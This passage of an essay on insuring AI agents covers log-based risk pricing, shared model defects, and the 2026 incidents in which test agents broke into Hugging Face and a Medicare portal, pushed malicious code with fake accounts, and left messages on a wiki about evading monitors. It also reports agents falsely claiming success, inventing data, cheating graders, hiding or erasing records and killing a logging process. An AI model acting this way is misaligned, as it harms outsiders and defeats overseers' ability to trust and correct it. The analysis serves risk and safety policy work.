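A further test used 5,000 coding logs to see whether the method could predict which runs would fail. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The log-based model reached 0.637, and a neural network that read the sequence of tools reached 0.676. An insurer might accept the log-based model's slightly lower score because the insurer can explain the result to a customer. But the run's risk score R alone reached only 0.548, and none of these scores is high. The test also predicted failed tasks rather than insured losses, and an agent can fail a task without costing anyone money or destroy data while completing one.

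These labels can't show how often agents cause losses in real businesses, how large the losses are, or whether insurers would pay the claims. They also can't show whether a vendor would spend more on safety to get a lower price, which matters most for funding. Xu and colleagues accept that their figures are not final insurance rates and present them as evidence for how to design policies. The figures are fairly convincing for that purpose, because insurers will overcharge careful customers if they set prices without considering what an agent does and for whom.

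### Agents without a fixed role

The paper's main theorem sets out when an insurer has enough logs for this kind of pricing to beat a flat price reliably. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of logs needed grows in proportion to

d ÷ Δ²

Here d is the number of features that the insurer reads from each log, and Δ is the reduction in squared pricing error that those features make possible. The number of logs needed doubles when d doubles and quadruples when Δ halves.

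A refund agent with five tools and a spending cap can meet this condition, because it has few features and thousands of its logs resemble each other. A general-purpose agent that might both repair software and negotiate a lease has many more possible features and hardly any comparable logs, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it. Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that explore freely, improve themselves or set new goals, which are the agents for which severe failures are the greatest worry.

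Even a narrow agent's history goes out of date when its developer replaces the model. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that existing logs can determine only part of the risk after a change to an agent's model or rules, and that estimating the rest requires new runs or wide margins of error.

### A defect that reaches every customer

Covering more customers makes an insurer's losses more predictable only if the losses are independent. Accumulation risk breaks that condition. Let q be the yearly chance of a model defect that affects every customer, μ₀ the average loss per customer in a normal year and μ₁ the average in a year with the defect. As the number of customers grows, the standard deviation of the average loss (its typical distance from the expected value) approaches

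√(q(1 − q)) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

With q = 0.01 and a gap of $50,000 between the two averages, that is

√(0.01 × 0.99) × $50,000 ≈ $4,975

Suppose each customer's ordinary losses also vary independently, with a standard deviation of $20,000. These losses add $2,000 to the uncertainty in the average loss across 100 customers, but only $200 across 10,000. The shared defect adds $4,975 regardless of the number of customers.

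The insurer could charge each customer the defect's expected cost of $500 a year. With 10,000 customers, this would bring in $5 million a year, but the defect would cost an extra $500 million in the year it occurred. The insurer would need a hundred years of these premiums to pay for that, or a great deal of capital or reinsurance.

In the paper's simulations, shared defects mattered less than whether the insurer charged enough for bad outcomes in general. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. Raising λ to 1 increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the cover. The simulations assumed no outside capital, so they overstate how often a real insurer would fail.

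Trout and colleagues give some reasons for optimism about shared defects. Developers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but much less when the model keeps running and gives bad answers. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions.

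For now, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures in the underlying model. An insurer could enforce this exclusion only with detailed logs of what the agent did. The exclusion also removes the insurer's financial reason to care about defects that only the model's developer can fix.

### When an agent hides its errors

The method of Xu and colleagues has an advantage against a dishonest agent because it scores actions and ignores the agent's account of them. In the Replit case, deleting the database would have scored highly whatever the agent said afterwards. The fake records would have counted for much less, because the paper's scale gives a database insert that can be undone an irreversibility of only 0.20.

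The score would fail to detect an agent that changes nothing and reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed runs on simulated customer-service tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of the failures. On another benchmark, some agents read data, changed nothing and then reported that the job was done. Reading has an irreversibility of zero, so such a run gets the same estimated risk as a harmless lookup, about 4.7%, even though the customer is still waiting for a refund or cancellation.

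Agents also invent information when their tools break. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. Adding one sentence to the instructions cut the rate of dishonesty to about a tenth. An insurer could reasonably require that sentence, since adding it costs almost nothing.

Better monitoring would catch some of the rest. In the telecom tasks that Advani studied, a simulated user could check the agent's work, and false claims of success fell to 3% of failures, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Simple statistical classifiers also spotted false claims much better than AI models acting as judges. An insurer could add checks like these to the log-based score, at least for errors that show up in a database the agent does not control.

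Deliberate concealment is harder to catch. An agent that slips a subtle flaw into a program is writing to a file whose earlier versions the system keeps, so α is 0.10, which caps the action's score at 0.10 however much damage the flaw does later. The log may also be incomplete. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, including one in which an agent shut down the process that was recording it. A simple search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of these actions. Xu and colleagues also use text patterns to classify an agent's actions, so their software may have a similar weakness.

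An insurer that relied on the formula alone would charge less for an agent that hid its mistakes. If the agent left so little evidence that v fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the expected claim in the earlier example would drop from $720 to $180. The harm would be the same, but the customer could prove less of it and so would bear more of the cost. The insurer could prevent this by refusing to cover agents without complete, tamper-proof logs.

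## The 2026 incidents in which agents attacked outside systems

In June and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and at a British government institute attacked outside websites, servers and a software project. Researchers had long studied the behaviour behind these attacks, such as cheating on tests and deceiving whoever checks the results, but it had rarely affected outsiders. If insurance can turn severe failures into funding for safety research, these incidents should have started that process.

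### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

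OpenAI had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, could hack. The company ran the test without some of the safeguards in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The agents instead got onto the internet to look for the answers, and tried Hugging Face because it seemed likely to host them.

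OpenAI states in its technical report that agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. No public figure exists for what it cost Hugging Face to contain and investigate the intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and no claim for damages by the company has become public.

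OpenAI might have prevented the attack by stopping its test after an alarm on 27 June. The alarm drew staff's attention to the test, but they let it continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The company made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Stopping a test after an alarm is simple and needs no research, and an insurer could easily require it.

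Training models that don't cheat is much harder, and nobody knows how to do it reliably. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and earned a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. Models also sometimes tried to erase or alter the records of their work so that the evaluator wouldn't notice. They wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning, which helped OpenAI find them, but a model that didn't write about them would be harder to catch.

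### The Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into the agency Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

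OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, at that stage, nobody believed personal information had been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

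OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days later. A delay of almost three months complicates insurance, because a victim can't claim for a breach it doesn't know about.

Taxpayers paid for the agency's investigation, a taskforce and a review by several government bodies. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026), OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing data about its agents' attacks. At that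 rate, a month of review costs over $15 million, as much as AIUC raised in its seed round. Much of the money presumably pays for searching old records, since the review covers billions of agent runs.

No lawsuit for damages over the Medicare breach has become public. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review. They include considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents and options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Mandatory reporting could help insurers a good deal because they have few claims to learn from.

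### Malicious code from a British test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models through a hacking exercise between 25 and 28 July, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real targets on the internet without the institute's approval. *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack* (Sellers, 2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which ran with its safety filters switched off, and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

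In the most serious case, an agent spent more than a day trying to get malicious code into a small open-source program for scanning networks. A student in Dallas noticed that the code looked dangerous and objected publicly. The agent then used fake accounts, one in the name of a German engineer, to vouch for the code and press the program's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The attack took up some of the student's and the maintainer's time, but there is no report of a financial loss or a legal claim.

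The institute later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so an insurer couldn't assume that all of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work.

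It is also unclear who would have owed damages if the maintainer had accepted the code. Anthropic trained the model, but the institute ran it without filters and with internet access. Deployers and developers are likely to have the same dispute over liability for commercial agents, though a deployer would usually leave more safeguards on.

### More cases and the first lawsuits

Other outsiders had suffered smaller harms. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors, and the wiki's moderators had to start deleting the pages. Such a wiki has hardly any income to lose, so even a long attack would produce a tiny insurance claim.

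*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, a later Fortune article, reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the company told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times. Although the two counts may use different definitions, an insurer that relied on published cases would probably have missed most of the incidents OpenAI knew about.

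The main lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach come from a nonprofit and a state, neither of which was the victim. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. LASST accuses OpenAI of entering Hugging Face's systems "knowingly and without permission" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). The suit also relies on a state law, in effect since January, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

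California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company created a public nuisance by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its testing. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces. The two sides may also dispute who discovered the attack. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found evidence of a link itself after an alarm on 19 July, and Hugging Face then helped confirm it.

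California wants an injunction, the return of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the fines would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

which is less than half a day of OpenAI's review at the reported rate. If it instead counted a million misled users, the fines would come to $2.5 billion. A sum like that would certainly get a developer's attention, but it might not interest insurers much, because liability policies often exclude fines and the return of profits. An award of damages to a victim would be more useful for pricing, and so far there isn't one.

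### Which policy would pay

Most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attacker taking down a server. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal, describes insurers working out whether an autonomous AI system fits their definition of an attacker.

Insurance coverage should be a fairly easy question for Hugging Face. Software from outside entered its systems without permission, which is an ordinary intrusion except that no person directed it. If Hugging Face had a cyber policy, the insurer could refuse the claim only if the policy's wording were unusually narrow.

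A company whose own agent causes the damage has a harder case. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of Armilla, told Reuters that the difficult losses have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Something close to this happened inside OpenAI, where agents left messages for one another on an internal service, using access that the company had given them. If that traffic alone had brought the service down, an insurer could have argued that nobody had broken in. (Agents did make the service fail in July, but by then they had also broken into it.)

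The same problem can arise in a routine failure. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, gives the example of a coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in April. If an agent has permission to change a database, its owner's cyber insurer may see no intrusion, and the owner's errors and omissions insurer may see no customer claim.

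Another difficulty is that liability policies generally exclude harm the insured intended. OpenAI did not plan to attack Hugging Face, but it asked its models to hack and removed safeguards. LASST's case requires it to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Proving that would give OpenAI's insurers a better argument for refusing to pay. California's new law makes it harder for a developer to blame its agent, but doesn't by itself make an accident intentional. A victim who wants an insurer to pay may therefore do better by alleging carelessness.

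An insurer that has paid a victim can often sue whoever caused the loss, a right called **subrogation**. Suppose a developer's agents break into 50 companies and cost each one $2 million (the figures are invented). The companies' cyber insurers pay $100 million and try to recover it from the developer. If the companies never bought the developer's model, they haven't agreed to a cap on liability, so the developer could owe the full amount. It would then have a strong reason to fund research into why its agents attack, even if no insurer had asked the companies about AI.

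Subrogation only works if the insurer can find out whose agent caused the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agent was responsible, and Services Australia did not know that anything had happened. In both cases, identifying the agent depended on the developer searching its own records and admitting that the agent was its own. An insurer could push for research into reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would be useful in its own right.

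### How cyber insurers responded

Within weeks of the Hugging Face announcement, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies and adapting the wording for autonomous systems. According to the Reuters article, insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applied to AI. Fewer were adding exclusions, though some general liability insurers had begun to exclude generative AI. QBE said its cyber policies would still pay when an AI event led to a conventional cyber incident. Its global head of cyber, Serene Davis, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Beazley said it was developing new cover as new risks emerged.

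Some executives were discussing narrower exclusions. Jenny Soubra of Verisk mentioned one for losses that a single model or platform causes at many organisations at once. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. Excluding losses from shared models would leave insurers with little reason to care about defects in those models.

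There is less evidence on prices. In July, experts expected agent attacks to make cyber claims more frequent (Snape, 2026, *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*). Sellers wrote in August that cyber insurers had spent months rewriting the assumptions behind their pricing. In November, the insurance broker Lockton warned that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). But that warning would also fit a routine failure, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier before anyone can check, and Lockton was describing a possible change in prices, not one that insurers had already made.

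### Whether the incidents raised money for research

No premium, policy condition or research grant can be traced to any of the three incidents. The incidents may still have affected insurance terms. Cyber policies usually last a year, so many companies won't have renewed since July. Insurers also rarely publish what they charge each client, and a private contract could easily contain a new condition. But if insurers had started paying for research on reward hacking, they would have had good reason to advertise it.

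A hopeful reading of the insurers' response is that, as claims arrive, they could learn which models attack outside systems and charge more to companies that use them. Insurers are keeping agent attacks inside cyber policies, and Munich Re estimates that the cyber market will grow from nearly $15 billion last year to roughly $28 billion by 2030. Cowbell's new policy for AI agents explicitly lists escape from established controls as a reason to pay.

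This is possible but seems some way off. Reuters found no reported damage from the incidents, so they gave insurers a warning but almost no data on losses. A cyber insurer also deals with the company that might be attacked. If the insurer thinks AI amplifies familiar risks, it will ask that company for familiar defences, such as fixing vulnerable software faster and controlling passwords better. These defences would have helped Hugging Face and Services Australia, and they also work against human attackers, but they would not have made OpenAI's models less prone to cheat.

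Most cyber insurers are still offering cover, so the pessimistic prediction that they will narrow their wording overstates what they have done so far. The prediction that they will leave research to developers better matches who has funded it. OpenAI's plan after the attack includes stronger security for its research systems, monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training and more alignment audits. The company also worked with two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. At least some of this is research on severe failures, and there is no sign that an insurer asked for it. Public embarrassment, government inquiries and OpenAI's own exposure are more likely explanations.

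Insurers will probably keep paying victims of agent attacks, try to avoid the largest shared losses, and have little influence on how developers train their models.

Customers may not have much influence either, because all three incidents happened in tests or internal work, not in products that businesses had bought. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around it. A customer's insurer, or an auditor for AIUC-1, would examine the model with those safeguards in place.

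The unprotected agents ran inside OpenAI, where no customer had a reason to ask for a certificate. An insurer covering OpenAI would have had reason to check how the company ran its tests, and could have required it to stop a test after a serious security alarm. In June, stopping would have cost very little.

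## What earlier insurers paid for: electricity, cars, anaesthesia, nuclear power and cyber

Insurers have paid for safety research before, and advocates of AI insurance often cite the examples. Trout and colleagues point to electrical testing, car crash research, safer anaesthesia, and the nuclear industry's recovery after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Safety improved in all of these fields, but insurers paid for the research in only some of them, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would have happened without insurers.

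### Electrical fires

As electricity spread through American buildings in the late nineteenth century, property insurers began paying for electrical fires. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote standards for electrical and fire safety equipment, tested products, and certified the ones that passed. Two years later fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, a private body that drafts model safety codes. According to CSIS, state and local governments almost always adopt such codes, because insurers grade each community on how strictly it enforces them and base their prices on the grade.

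Insurers treated UL's mark as a sign that a product was insurable, and retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect it. Electrical codes then began to require that certain equipment be approved by UL or a similar laboratory, though no law requires UL's mark specifically. Insurers no longer fund UL, and manufacturers pay it to test their products. AIUC hopes to repeat this pattern with its certificate for AI agents. The pattern is promising for safety funding because insurers had to support the laboratory only until demand for its mark brought in enough testing fees.

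In 1995, UL investigated arc-fault circuit interrupters, which cut the power when electricity jumps across a gap in damaged wiring. It introduced a standard for them in late 1996, and the American electrical code has included a requirement for them since 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Trout and colleagues note that home fires involving an electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The interrupters probably account for some of the decline, but the code mainly governs new wiring, and houses changed in many other ways over those 23 years.

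### Crash tests and stronger roofs

Car insurers come closest to what AI safety researchers would want, because they pay for research directly and publish it. Three associations representing 80% of the American car insurance market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, it began by supporting other people's safety work and became an independent research organisation a decade later. Car insurers still provide all its funding. IIHS's *Membership* lists more than 100 of them, which together write 94% of private car liability premiums in the United States.

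The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, publishes insurers' losses for each make and model of car. Its operating budget was about $4.8 million in 2024, according to Impala's *HIGHWAY LOSS DATA INSTITUTE*. OpenAI's review of its agents' attacks would cost that much in ten days at the reported rate, so pooling claims data doesn't have to be expensive. IIHS pays for the crash tests from its own budget.

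The institute's research on roofs produced new knowledge as well as test scores. Earlier studies had found no link between the strength of a vehicle's roof and injuries in rollovers. In testimony to the Senate, IIHS (2008) described a study of midsize SUVs, which are similar in most ways but differ in roof strength. The study examined almost 23,000 real rollovers from 1997 to 2005 and adjusted for the driver's age, the vehicle's stability and the state where the crash happened. Drivers of SUVs with stronger roofs had a lower risk of serious or fatal injury, whichever measure of roof strength the researchers used.

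The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, found the same relationship in its own data. Engineers express a roof's strength as the force it can withstand divided by the vehicle's weight. In NHTSA's model, each increase of one in that ratio cut the odds of severe injury by about 14% for people who stayed inside the vehicle. Strengthening a roof from twice the vehicle's weight to four times would therefore multiply the odds by

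0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74

which is a reduction of 26%.

Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in vehicles from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. They credit much of the fall to design changes prompted by IIHS ratings. NHTSA's estimate makes this plausible, since manufacturers wanted good ratings and stronger roofs protect people. However, the study behind the 27% figure also looked at side airbags and other improvements, so the figure is an upper bound on the effect of stronger roofs. Some manufacturers might also have strengthened roofs without the ratings.

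Total road deaths are weaker evidence of the institute's effect. Deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century, but IIHS existed for less than half of that time. Harkey (2025), speaking for IIHS, told Congress that crash deaths had risen by nearly 30%. Vehicle research can do little about drivers who speed or drive drunk.

### Monitors in the operating theatre

When the main research effort in anaesthesia began, anaesthesiologists were 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for 11% of the money insurers paid in claims, according to OpenAnesthesia. This gave both the doctors and their insurers a reason to look for the cause.

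In the mid-1980s James Holzer, who directed loss control at Harvard's malpractice insurer, CRICO, asked the heads of anaesthesia at the university's teaching hospitals to reduce their claims. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), they set up a committee to review past claims and then wrote the specialty's first practice standards. The standards drew partly on 13 years of loss data. APSF's *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* forecast that Harvard anaesthesiologists would pay 33% less for insurance in 1989 than in 1988, though that included a general cut for all specialties.

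The national research effort was the Closed Claims Project, which the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the University of Washington started in 1984 to study malpractice claims that had been settled or decided in court. It is the best-known example of insurers' data improving medicine, but the profession paid for the research itself. According to *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001), the society provided the money, its members volunteered to review the files, and insurers supplied them.

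Insurers contributed more through their prices. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) lists discounts in several states, mostly between 15% and 25%, for doctors who followed the society's monitoring standards. To qualify, doctors generally had to use a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. In Massachusetts in 1990, the 20% discount on a $17,219 premium saved each doctor about $3,400 a year. A Texas insurer offered a 6% discount in 1987 and later raised it to 25%.

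Claims fell quickly in Massachusetts. Before the programme, the insurer received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. It received none between January 1988 and March 1989, and two in the following 11 months. These numbers are small. The discount also may not have been essential, since Turpin describes a Colorado insurer whose claims fell too, though its safety guidelines were optional and it didn't reward doctors for following them.

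The nationwide fall in anaesthesia deaths is less certain than advocates suggest. Trout and colleagues put the death rate at 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s and 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, a tenfold improvement. A hospital study, *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, reviews other research and finds a two- or threefold improvement since the 1980s. Medical Economics gives a higher early rate, 2 deaths in 10,000 by the early 1980s. Researchers used different methods, so the size of the fall depends a good deal on which studies one compares.

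Posner offers more consistent evidence from the claims themselves. Death and brain damage made up 56% of claims from the 1970s and 32% of those from the 1990s. Claims that began with a breathing problem, which the new monitors could detect, fell from 36% to 14%. APSF's *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* described the causes of the improvement as "hotly debated" at the time, but gave considerable credit to the standards and the monitors.

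The monitors already existed when insurers began to reward their use. AI insurers could likewise reward known safeguards, such as spending limits on an agent or designs that resist hidden instructions. But no monitor yet reliably shows when a model is concealing its aims, and insurers couldn't offer a discount for using one until somebody had paid to invent it.

### Nuclear plants that insured each other

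After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators realised that they could suffer enormous uninsured damage to their own plants. They formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with backing from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a **mutual**, meaning an insurer owned by its policyholders. INPO accredits the training of plant operators, organises inspections by staff from other plants, and pools data on incidents. Operators that do well pay lower premiums.

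The same companies ran the reactors, paid for INPO and owned the mutual insurer. If one plant had a bad accident, the others would have to help pay for it through the mutual and might face public hostility and new regulation. Each operator therefore had a strong reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants.

Trout and colleagues say that serious incidents, such as partial core melts, declined sharply, and that nuclear insurers began to keep more of the risk and pass less to reinsurers. They do not separate INPO's effect from that of the federal regulator, which also tightened its rules after the accident. The case is still strong, because the insurer's owners bore the losses and could act directly on what they learned.

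Nuclear insurers also estimated the risk of rare disasters surprisingly well with little data. They estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), while a government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. They employed engineers and inspected plants in person, so their success suggests that an insurer could learn something about severe AI failures before claims arrive. Assessing AI would be harder, though, because engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how a large model might.

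### Cyber insurance after ransomware

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance and the least encouraging. The market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and never developed a reliable way to check what clients said about their security. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the same weakness when they criticise crude questionnaires.

The best evidence that cyber insurers improved security comes from the period after a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Premiums rose abruptly in 2020 and 2021, and insurers came to agree on minimum controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Trout and colleagues think insurers might have reduced the surge by agreeing on these requirements earlier. Competition made that difficult, because an insurer that required more than its rivals could lose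 the client.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, is more favourable. It credits insurers' requirements with improving protection across the whole industry and predicts that AI insurance will do the same. These requirements probably helped, since a stolen password is less useful to a criminal who also needs a second proof of identity. But the article doesn't estimate how many attacks they prevented, and companies were also reacting to the attacks themselves. Multi-factor authentication already existed, so companies met the requirement by spending money on adopting it, not on research.

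Cyber insurers have sometimes made it harder to learn from failures. Trout and colleagues cite *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, as evidence that insurers have helped clients hide damaging information that could hurt them in lawsuits. This can save the insurer money on the current claim, but it leaves other companies exposed to the same weakness.

In 2021, seven insurers, including AIG, Beazley and Chubb, formed CyberAcuView to combine and analyse their data. Osental describes it as a research and coordination firm in *Cyber consortium backed by insurers including AIG, Chubb and The Hartford*. This was progress, but it came more than two decades after the first cyber policies and after the worst of the ransomware surge had begun.

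Cyber insurers also pay for only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, according to estimates that Trout and colleagues report. If research prevented $100 million of losses, insurers would together save only $1 million to $10 million. They would have little reason to spend $20 million on it, even though society would gain five times what it cost.

### The free-rider problem

Even when research would save insurers more than it costs, each would prefer that somebody else pay. Suppose 20 insurers have equal shares of the market for insuring AI agents, and a $10 million research programme would cut their claims by $60 million (the figures are invented). Each insurer would save $3 million, so none would fund the programme alone. If they divided the cost equally, each would pay $500,000 and gain $2.5 million overall. But an insurer that refused to join would still save the full $3 million if the other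 19 went ahead.

An insurer will pay for published research by itself only if

market share × total reduction in claims > cost of the research

In this example, it would need more than a sixth of the market, and in practice a larger share, because competition eventually forces insurers to pass on some of the savings to customers. Trout and colleagues reply that lower premiums bring in new customers. That is true, but the insurers that paid nothing also benefit.

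An insurer could solve this problem for itself by keeping the results secret. It could then avoid agents that are likely to fail, or charge more to cover them, but its rivals' clients wouldn't become any safer. Insurers in new markets often guard their claims data to keep this kind of advantage. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 allows insurers to pool this data, so the law is not the main obstacle.

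The older institutions got around the free-rider problem in different ways. UL could charge manufacturers for tests. Anaesthesiologists paid through a professional society that cared about its members' reputation as well as their premiums, and nuclear operators shared a mutual insurer. IIHS persuaded almost the whole car insurance market to join, but it still has to work to keep its members. Under its 2025–29 strategic plan, it intends to monitor how much each insurer uses its services and tailor its retention efforts accordingly.

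### How AI agents compare

The precedents suggest that insurers are most likely to support research when they have pooled data, a hazard that changes slowly, and clear rules about who pays. They also need a way to make rivals share the cost. Having few competitors would help but isn't essential, as IIHS's large membership shows.

AI insurers don't yet have much data to pool. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that deploy AI barely appear in it, so even a complete collection of these cases would be of limited use for pricing insurance for a bookkeeping agent. Some large brokers are assembling their own data, but Trout and colleagues warn that this could just create bigger data silos.

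They also see some advantages over cyber insurance. A company can report how often an agent invents facts without helping hackers or revealing anybody's personal data. Information about agents goes out of date within months, so an insurer loses less by sharing it. However, old data is also worth less to the insurers that receive it.

The speed of change is the biggest difference from the older cases. An injury took five years on average to reach the Closed Claims database, as Posner reports. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, five years would contain 15 doublings:

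2^15 = 32,768

An AI version of the project working at the same speed would study agents whose longest tasks were about 1/33,000 as long as those of agents then in use. The trend may not last that long, but even a two-year delay would mean a 64-fold difference. Trout and colleagues point out that fast development also lets companies fix problems sooner. They estimate that a cycle of development, use and learning takes about eight months for agents, compared with ten years for cars. Insurers could benefit if they collected test results and near misses instead of waiting for closed claims.

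Clear liability helped earlier insurers decide what was worth preventing. After American states settled who should pay for workplace injuries and required employers to insure against them, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery also contributed. AI insurers lack this clarity. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* lists data providers and system integrators among the parties that may dispute who is to blame. An insurer that expects to argue that someone else is liable for a loss has less reason to study how to prevent it.

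Many companies insure deployers, and those that exclude failures in the underlying model have little to gain from research on it. But the main model developers are few enough to form a mutual insurer, as the nuclear operators did.

### Joint research and incident data by late 2026

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues recommended that insurers build a shared incident database. They also proposed a research body, modelled on IIHS, that would develop protections such as circuit breakers to slow or isolate groups of agents that behave abnormally. As of early December, no insurer appears to have announced a joint research body or a shared database for AI agents. Some insurers may be exchanging data privately, but that would do little to help outside researchers.

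Other groups have started to collect incidents. The founder of the public AI Incident Database began work on it in 2018, inspired by the way aviation and nuclear power learn from failures. The database relies on public reports, which rarely include an agent's logs. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that the Future Society, a nonprofit, was calling for a national database, with support from several other organisations. CSIS has since proposed one at NIST, the federal standards agency, modelled on American aviation's system for collecting safety reports.

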